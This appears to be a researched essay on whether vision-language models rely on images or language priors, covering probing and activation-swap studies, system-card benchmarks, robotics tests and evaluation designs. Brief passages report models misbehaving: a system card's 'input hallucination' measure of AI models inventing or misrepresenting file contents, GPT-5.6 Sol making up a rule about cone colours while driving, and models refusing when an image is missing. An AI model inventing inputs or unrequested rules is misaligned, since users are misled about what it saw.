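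Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the internal change predicted a change in the output. For each pair and layer, they calculated how far the edit moved the probe towards the correct count and away from the usual one, and how far it moved the model's own prediction in the same direction. In layers 12 to 23, the two were only weakly related. An increase of one standard deviation in the internal change went with an increase of 0.12 in the output change, measured in natural-log odds. In layers 24 to 35, the corresponding increase was 0.88.

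Correlations can't show which internal numbers cause the answer, so the researchers also swapped numbers between runs. They ran the model on the ordinary picture, but at one layer they replaced the numbers at the last prompt position with those from a run on the edited picture. They then let the remaining layers run and measured the change in the log odds of the edited count against the usual one. The table shows the average change for swaps at three points within each of three layers.

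| Layer | Before attention | After attention | End of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 27 | 0.067 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| 28 | 0.223 | 0.231 | 0.232 |

The jump comes from the attention step of layer 27. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, so this is probably where the last position picks up much of the difference between the two pictures that affects the answer.

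Editing the picture also had only a small effect on the model's prediction. After the final layer, the model computes its answer from the last position alone, so a swap there reproduces its prediction for the edited picture. That swap changed the log odds by 0.301, which is the entire average effect of the edit and multiplies the odds of the correct count by about 1.35. If the model assigned two legs 100 times the probability of three for the ordinary ostrich, it would still assign two legs about 74 times the probability of three for the three-legged one. The attention step in layer 27 supplied a little over half of this effect.

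Late swaps were partly bound to matter more than early ones, because by the final layer the last position alone determines the answer. A swap in a middle layer also leaves the ordinary picture's image tokens in place, so later layers can attend to them again and undo the change. The weak effect of middle-layer swaps therefore doesn't prove that visual information in those layers is useless.

### Where the visual information sits

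Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, mostly on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. For nine of the models, they took the internal activations from a picture of the object in its usual colour and inserted them while the model was processing the recoloured version. Replacing the activations at only the last position changed the answer from the colour shown to the usual colour in 0–1% of cases, compared with 60–84% when they were replaced at every position.

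The second result is to be expected, because replacing every position in a layer makes the rest of the computation the same as for the ordinary picture. The model therefore has to give the answer it would give for a yellow banana.

In the more informative experiment, replacing only the image tokens changed 51–84% of answers, and replacing only the text tokens changed 0–2%. At the layers the researchers chose, colour information was still almost entirely in the image tokens. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that much of the effect reaches the last position in a late attention step. It also explains why a swap at the last position can miss visual information that the model has not yet moved there.

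An earlier study, *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024), found that the question's tokens store global information about the image. The two results are compatible if this global information moves into the question's tokens early, while a detail such as the banana's colour stays in the image tokens until the model uses it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured how much a model's activations differed between the blue banana and the yellow one, and compared right answers with wrong ones. They used the layers before those where the colour in the picture usually overtook the typical colour. In seven of the ten models, the average difference for right answers was within 4% of the average for wrong answers. If poor perception caused the failures, the difference should have been clearly smaller when the model answered "yellow" for the blue banana.

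They add that the final preference for one colour over the other strongly predicts whether a model answers correctly, with a correlation of 0.847, while the strength of the earlier visual signal does not. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause because the final preference is practically the answer itself, so the comparison of successes and failures is better evidence.

### Training the backbone to use the detail

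If the encoder already supplies the needed detail, training the backbone alone should help. Zhou and colleagues trained only the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLMBias pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%.

Memorisation might explain some of the improvement. The training set contained about 300 original images from VLMBias, each in about 30 slightly altered versions. A model can learn that one ostrich has three legs without getting better at counting legs. The researchers also had the model write a five-part answer that describes the visual evidence before giving a number, which may have helped.

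They then put layers from the trained model into the original one. Accuracy rose most when they replaced the last 14 to 20 layers, while replacing only the middle layers raised it to 24.3%. Combining layers from two models can cause problems, so this result locates the failure only roughly, but it suggests that the failure involves much more of the backbone than layer 27.

Adjusting a model without training it has achieved much less. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues strengthened the visual signal in early layers, which improved models' use of the image by at most 3.8% and made some models worse. If a small adjustment were enough to make a model choose the correct answer, these changes would probably have worked better.

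### Encoders on their own and inside a model

Another way to find where visual information gets lost is to give the encoder and the full model the same task. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this with four encoders, each connected to the language model Vicuna. The encoders stayed frozen while the connector was trained, so each full model used the same features that the researchers tested separately.

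In three of the six tasks, the goal is to match a point marked in one picture to one of four points, labelled A to D, in a second picture, for instance the same leg on another animal. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its features at the marked point with those at A to D and chose the most similar, which requires no training. The full model received the same pictures with a multiple-choice question. The table shows percentage accuracy for DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without text.

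| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match points in the same scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match parts with the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Judge which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match artistic styles | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object among 3D shapes | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

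The full model did far worse than its encoder on every task, and often no better than with a blank image. Its letter choices also resembled those it made without an image. The same drop occurred with the other three encoders and in the widely used models Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL.

The comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers' program already had the locations of the five points and the instruction to compare them. The full model had to find the points, match them to their letters and work out that it should compare features across two pictures. Its scores of 17.0% and 15.5%, well below chance, suggest that the model also struggled with the format.

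Further tests address some of these objections. Similar readouts still worked on the features throughout the connector and most of the backbone, so the full model had not simply destroyed the information. Training a few extra prompt tokens on 1,000 examples barely helped. The researchers also trained the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the backbone usually helped most, and on the matching tasks it increased attention to the marked points. The backbone may have learned what the task was as well as how to use the features, but the main obstacle for these tasks was not in the encoder.

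### Missing or unused?

The rival explanation is that encoders don't capture the details in the first place. It became prominent with MMVP, a benchmark introduced by Tong and colleagues in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). MMVP consists of questions about pairs of pictures that look clearly different to people but have very similar features in CLIP, the encoder in many open models. If CLIP represents a dog facing left and a dog facing right almost identically, the backbone is unlikely to tell them apart. Tong and colleagues therefore traced many visual failures to weaknesses in the encoder.

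Poor results on MMVP are consistent with this. In Zhang's tests, the six open models answered 51% to 75% of its two-option questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. But a classifier can still tell very similar features apart if they differ consistently, and a low score for the full model doesn't show whether the encoder lost the difference or the backbone failed to use it. Zhang lists the same CLIP encoder for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, but they scored 53% and 62%, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the score. LLaVA-NeXT has a different backbone and can process images in more detail.

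*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested the encoder explanation by training linear probes on the outputs of the encoder and the connector. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the breed of a dog | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Count one to four objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
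| Tell where one object is relative to another | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

For dog breeds and counting, the visual features contained far more information than the model used. The gap for breeds may have little to do with language priors, though. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, so the model may never have learned which features go with the name "Pekinese".

The encoder's features seem to contain more information about positions than Chandhok and colleagues' probe found. The probe was right only about half the time, so they blame the encoder, as Tong and colleagues do. But in their own results, LLaVA-1.5-7B used the same features to answer 63.0% of the position questions correctly, and the 13-billion-parameter version answered 74.0%. Vicuna, the text-only language model behind LLaVA-1.5, scored 25.6% without the pictures, so the additional accuracy must have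 come from the features. The probe probably missed the information because the researchers first averaged the features over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about where things are.

A probe can therefore show that information is present, but not that it is missing. The same caution applies to Lan and colleagues' finding that features from different parts of a picture become more alike in the encoder's deeper layers. They suggest that this makes fine detail harder to use. It may well, but BlindTest's probes still distinguished touching circles from separate ones almost perfectly, even with features averaged over the whole picture.

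Attention patterns give further evidence that models fail to use details they have. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that deep layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting those parts improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training. However, a high attention weight doesn't prove that a model has read the detail correctly, and masking the rest of the picture may help simply by removing distractions.

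On the tasks researchers have probed, most failures in these open models are better explained by the model not using visual information it has than by the encoder not capturing it. The evidence is strongest where a probe can recover the correct answer itself, such as for line crossings, object counts and dog breeds. It is much weaker for the blur tests, and it doesn't extend to details too small for the encoder's resolution. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues still want better encoders, partly because people beat vision models at judging 3D shapes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of optical illusions, lists low resolution and tangled visual features as possible causes of failure alongside strong language priors.

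Visual information can also go unused for different reasons. The backbone may not have learned what a feature means, it may fail to find the relevant image tokens, or it may extract the detail but still favour the usual answer. Only the last two fit Zhou and colleagues' definition of visual ignorance, and only the last is a direct conflict with a prior. More training examples might fix the first without making the model less likely to favour the usual answer over the image.

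### From small open models to frontier ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. Closed models can make the same errors, as GPT-5 did with VLMBias's edited animals, but outsiders can't check whether GPT-5's middle layers contained the right number.

Larger models use the image more in some of the tests. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' colour experiment, InternVL2 preferred the colour shown for 58% of pictures with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% with 7 billion parameters to 96% with 72 billion, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%. With dog breeds, enlarging LLaVA-NeXT's backbone from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy from 31.0% to 49.4%. The encoder probe stayed at about 91%, so the larger backbone used more of the same information but still left much of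 it unused. Zhang found no such improvement in sensitivity to blur between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

The exact locations are unlikely to carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues performed their swaps only in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the link between the internal change and the output became consistently strong about 71% of the way through the backbone. This happened at 59% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at 77% in LLaVA. The results from these small models show that an encoder can supply a detail, and the backbone can represent it, without the detail deciding the answer, but not how often this happens in a frontier model.

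Reasoning makes the comparison even harder, because most of these experiments measure the prediction just before a short answer, whereas many frontier models write a long chain of reasoning first. Blurring a spoon in the image might change the conclusion of that reasoning without changing its first word. The model could also return to the image tokens many times before it answers, or rely increasingly on its own text.

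## What developers measure and what they can infer from it

Developers can examine the internal numbers of their closed models, which outsiders can't, and can also run any test on the inputs. They publish many of their results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's recent cards give detailed scores for image tasks, but a score obtained with the image doesn't show how much the image contributed to it.

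### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports three image benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, CharXiv and FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reported four different ones:

- Chartography asks for values from specialised charts, such as candlestick charts and wind roses.
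- BenchCAD asks for code that rebuilds an industrial part from pictures of it.
- GDP.pdf sets professional tasks based on long documents.
- OSWorld 2.0 has the model operate a computer.

Anthropic ran most of these benchmarks with and without tools. In February the only tool was an image cropper. In September the model also had the image as a file, with software to process it.

| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools |
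|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The model had the image or document in all of these runs. The multimodal sections of the two cards, and of Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, report no scores for runs without it. Anthropic may have run such tests without publishing the results.

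The missing baseline matters most for MMMU-Pro, because GPT-5.1 answered nearly half of its questions without images. The screenshot version requires a model to read the question from an image, but the model may still answer from the question's text alone and ignore the diagram next to it.

Chartography's questions are probably much harder to answer without the image. Few people could guess a value on an unfamiliar chart, and an answer counts only if it falls within a range that experts set for that chart. Guessing is therefore less of a worry with the newer benchmarks, although Anthropic says it chose them because they resemble professional work.

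A baseline would still be useful for BenchCAD. Its score compares the part that the model's code produces, $A$, with the correct part, $B$:

$$\frac{\text{volume of } A \cap B}{\text{volume of } A \cup B}$$

Intersection over union is the volume two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together. If the shapes have equal volumes, a score of 0.437 means they share about 61% of that volume, and 0.843 means about 91%. A model that always wrote the code for a plain block would probably overlap somewhat with many parts, so even a model that can't see the image could score well above zero.

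### What the gains from tools show

Cropping raised Opus 4.6's FigQA score by 20.3 points. A crop adds nothing to the text of the question, so the extra visual detail probably changed many answers. This is fairly good evidence that the vision pathway contributes to this model's answers about figures. (Some of the gain could come from the additional steps the model takes when it has a tool.)

Chartography's larger gain is harder to interpret because a model that has the image as a file can measure the curve with a program. In that case, the vision encoder may have told the model little more than the type of chart. Anthropic gave the model the cropping tool and the software together, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from looking more closely and how much came from computation.

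### Invented inputs

The September card also reports on "input hallucination", which Anthropic defines as inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user. AI investigators put the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another model scored the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models did.

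An image can be a file, but the definition doesn't mention images and the card has no separate result for them. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about mirages. A model could report text files accurately and still describe an X-ray that nobody attached. Anthropic also cautions that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

Inputs can go missing in a developer's own tests too. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its software for GDP.pdf had been unnecessarily cutting off documents longer than 100 pages. Fixing the error raised scores significantly, so models had apparently been answering questions about documents with missing pages. Counting how often they pointed out the missing pages would have been a realistic test of whether they notice a missing input.

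The "Vision" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combined text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model can decline a dangerous request because of its wording, so a safe response doesn't show that it interpreted the picture. OpenAI published a test with missing images for the earlier GPT-5 card, using CharXiv questions.

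### Operating a computer

Tasks in which the text can't supply the answer give the best evidence that the vision pathway contributes. Success on these tasks counts as evidence only if the model receives the pixels themselves rather than a description of them.

OSWorld 2.0 requires a model to use visual input. Its 108 long tasks run on a live Ubuntu computer, where the model receives screenshots and responds with up to 500 mouse and keyboard actions per task. A model may predict from its training where a menu usually is, but it needs a screenshot to determine where a particular window has opened or whether an error message has just appeared. Even if it types commands in a terminal, it has to read the results from a screenshot. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks and earned 77.9% of the available partial credit.

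Much of what the model reads on a screen is text, though, so OSWorld 2.0 is a weaker test of its ability to judge shapes or count objects. The benchmark's scores also depend on how Anthropic defines success. The July card reported a "success rate" of 70.57% for Opus 5, but when Anthropic tested it again on revised tasks for the September card, it completed 39.6% of them in full and scored 75.4% with partial credit. The July figure probably included partial credit too.

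WebArena, which tests how well models use websites, is weaker evidence that a model uses the image. Opus 4.6 scored 68.0%, but it received each page's DOM, a text description of the page's structure, as well as screenshots, so it could have found many buttons from the text alone. GDP.pdf has a similar problem because a PDF can store its words as text.

OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it has to read pages as images. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on the harder part of the benchmark when given text already extracted from the pages. The closely related Fable 5 scored 57.9% when the software company Databricks gave it the pages as images. The two tests used different software, which may explain part of the difference.

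Playing a video game also requires a model to track a changing picture. Artvoice's *Fable 5 Is Anthropic's Most Capable AI Model Ever Released* reports that Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had needed tools that supplied maps and information about the state of the game. Fable 5 had probably learned a lot about the game from online guides. But a guide can't show where the character is at a given moment, so the screenshots must have helped.

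### Driving a car and controlling robots

In DrivingBench, four models tried to drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones in an empty car park. The Czech car magazine Auto.cz reports in *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* that the models received camera images and data from the car, then chose the steering, speed and duration of each movement. The driving software openpilot carried out their commands.

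GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second, driving 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. It may have remembered some of the layout on the second attempt, but it couldn't have on the first. The question didn't include the cones' positions either, so the model almost certainly used the camera images.

The other models received the same kind of input and did worse. Claude Fable 5.1 completed at most 45% of the course, Grok 4.6 completed 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 6%. GPT-5.6 Sol made up a rule that a cone's colour showed which side of the track it marked, so a model can add assumptions even when it has an image.

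General models can also control robot arms directly. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that GPT-6 Astra seems able to choose the gripper's exact positions, whereas earlier language models mostly gave instructions to a separate robotics model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which models control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed other frontier models and most systems built specifically to control robots.

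A high score on RoboDojo can hide large differences in performance between tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly topped its leaderboard, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it did best on tasks that also required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The model still had to find the tiles in the camera images, but it did much of the rest of the task using what it had learned from text.

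In some robot systems, a separate model processes the camera images. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that newer models succeeded more often when they could use separate policies that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. When these models controlled the arm directly at a low level, they completed the full task at most 5.5% of the time. Success with a separate policy is evidence about the whole system, but only weak evidence about the language model's own vision pathway.

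The same question arises when models write code to control a robot. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested this with a simulated humanoid that had a camera on its head. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. A program can process the camera image before the model uses it, so the perfect warehouse scores don't show how much the models' own vision contributed. The failures aren't clear evidence about vision either, because the robots had particular trouble grasping things.

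An older experiment is easier to interpret. In 2023, Google trained a vision-language model called RT-2 to produce robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot chose the right photo, although its robot training data had never included her. It had learned what she looks like from internet data, but it needed the camera image to find her photo. One correct choice among three photos could be luck. Repeating the request with the photos rearranged would have ruled that out.

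### Three readings of the evidence

A model with a high mirage score may still see well enough, because the score could reflect benchmark questions that can be answered without the images. GPT-6 Astra couldn't have driven between the cones without using the camera, however many exam questions it can answer without a picture.

But leaks can't explain failures on questions whose text gives no useful clue or points to the wrong answer. GPT-5 counted the legs correctly on fewer than 5% of the edited animals in VLMBias. Without tools, Fable 5.1 got more than half of Chartography's questions wrong. A model that sees well enough for one task also may not see well enough for another. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a test from June 2026, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, but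 their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's.

Another reading is that models rely heavily on language priors and that high scores hide this. The best support comes from conflict tests, in which most wrong answers match the usual answer. In some small open models, researchers also recovered the correct count from the middle layers when the model gave the usual count. A benchmark of ordinary images would rarely expose reliance on priors, because the usual answer is mostly correct for those images.

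Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that Asadi and colleagues' results are a sign that something is deeply wrong. He expects jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as architect and film editor, to be safe until researchers develop entirely new techniques. He also dismisses humanoid home robots that can't understand the visual world as demos.

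The results don't support such a broad conclusion. A text-only model topped a chest X-ray benchmark, which shows that the benchmark is a poor test of vision but doesn't show that other models can't use images. Conflict tests use pictures in which the prior is wrong, so they can't measure how often models rely on priors with ordinary pictures. Models are also improving quickly at tasks that require the image. On Chartography without tools, the score rose from 17.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 42.6% for Fable 5.1. Marcus's doubts about home robots have better support, given the laundry example, but his explanation may be wrong if the main problem is grasping.

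A more cautious reading is that researchers can measure how much a model's answers depend on the image overall, but still don't understand well how the image affects those answers. This is closest to what Asadi and colleagues argue. They don't claim that all high scores are invalid, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism behind mirages. They want other researchers to test their explanation by examining and altering models' internal numbers and by training models under controlled conditions.

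Zhou and colleagues traced part of the effect of an edited picture to a single attention step late in a small open model, so the account above may understate what researchers already know. Adding two sentences to the prompt changed GPT-5.1's accuracy without images, so any figure for how much a model depends on images applies only to the questions and prompts used to measure it.

With that correction, the cautious reading fits the evidence best. It is consistent with both a model that steers between real cones and one that answers that a five-legged dog has four legs. Each of the other two readings has trouble explaining one of these results.

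### Removing and swapping images

Developers don't need to examine a model's internals to learn a good deal about whether it uses the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of these models include runs without each type of input, and that developers report how much the image changes the score. For a benchmark like Chartography, this would mean running 100 more questions. The score without images would show roughly how much the text reveals about the answers, but it may be too low because some models refuse to answer when the image is missing.

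Swapping in a different image avoids this problem, because the model still has a normal-looking input. But random swaps can make a model seem less dependent on images than it is. Suppose that 90 of every 100 chest X-rays are normal and a model reads all of them perfectly. If each question comes with a random other patient's X-ray, the model is still right whenever both patients are normal or both are not. That happens with probability

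$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

The model's accuracy falls only from 100% to 82% after the swap, although its answers depend entirely on the X-rays. A model that always answers "normal" scores 90% before and after the swap.

Developers can solve this by swapping in only X-rays with a different correct answer. A model that reads X-rays perfectly will then change its answer every time, while a model that ignores the image never will. A real model would fall in between, and its mistakes on the original X-rays would help developers distinguish misreading from reliance on the prior.

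Comparing answers one image at a time also matters, because a model can use the images without changing its overall distribution of answers. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of a model's responses to a type of question with and without images. They argue that if the distribution barely changes, the model isn't using the image. But suppose 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia. Without X-rays, a model answers "pneumonia" for 30 patients at random. With X-rays, it gives that answer for exactly the 30 who have it. The distribution is the same in both cases, even though the X-rays determine every answer in the second.

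An error in a benchmark's instructions can serve as an unplanned swap test. BenchCAD originally gave the wrong camera position for all four pictures of each part, and Anthropic corrected the instructions. Comparing scores before and after the correction would show how much a model relied on the written positions when the pictures contradicted them.

For models with tools, developers could also vary how they provide the image. On Chartography, they could provide it through the vision pathway, as a file that software can process, or both. The file-only score would show how well a model can do using code without seeing the chart directly. A separate run with only the cropping tool would show how much a closer look helps.

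Comparisons like these can also help after a model's release. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study in which a system for heart images compared its component models' answers with those they gave when the question was altered or the image was left out. The component models still produced mirages, but the system as a whole produced none and kept its diagnostic accuracy. Every check requires more runs of the models, so the checks are easier to justify for a medical diagnosis than for a casual question about a photograph.

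### Editing one detail

To learn which part of an image affects a model's answer, a developer has to edit one detail and keep everything else the same. If erasing a nodule from an X-ray changes the answer from "nodule" to "normal", the model probably used the nodule or something else the edit removed.

Edits can leave traces, such as a smooth patch where the nodule used to be. To control for this, developers can make an edit of the same size in a part of the image that is irrelevant to the question. If the answer changes just as often, the model is responding to the edit rather than the nodule.

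If the answer doesn't change, the model's replies alone can't show whether the encoder missed the detail or the backbone failed to use it.

### What access to the internals adds

Researchers need the model's internal activations to tell these explanations apart. Suppose Fable 5.1 misreads a value in a chart. If a probe can recover the right value from the model's middle layers, a sharper encoder is unlikely to help much, and training the backbone to use the information would be a better fix. If no probe can recover it, higher resolution may help.

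For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic used several internal methods to investigate the model's behaviour as part of its alignment assessment. These included attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model's computation contribute to its output. A similar study of chart reading could show whether a frontier model also has the late coupling between visual information and the answer that researchers have found in small open models.

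Internal tests also have limits. Replacing numbers inside the model can put it into a state that no real image would produce. Finding the cause of a failure also doesn't show how common it is. A developer who knew exactly how a model miscounts legs would still need ordinary accuracy tests to find out whether it does so once in ten pictures or once in a thousand.

### Why a result may not hold in a new domain

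How much a model relies on the image depends on the question as well as the model. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, models lost most of their accuracy on scanned documents when the images were removed, but very little on microscopy. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model's skill with everyday images may not carry over to a specialised field such as chest X-rays.

A finding about a model's internal mechanisms in one domain may also fail to hold in another. A model may have learned which visual features go with the word "spoon" but not which go with the name of a rare disease. The attention step that carries information about an animal's legs may carry little about the position of a lesion, which could depend on different image tokens and layers. Finding the same mechanism in both everyday and medical images would make it more plausible that it works in a third domain, but only a test there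 could confirm it.

A hospital that wants to use a model on its own scans has to test it on those scans. If the model gets every pair right in a random sample of 300 pairs of scans with different correct answers, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. A model that failed on 1% of pairs would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time.

That figure applies only to the kinds of scans and questions in the sample. A new scanner could change how the images look, and a new form could change how the questions are worded. A single word can matter as much as the choice between "mole" and "lesion" did in Vohra's test.
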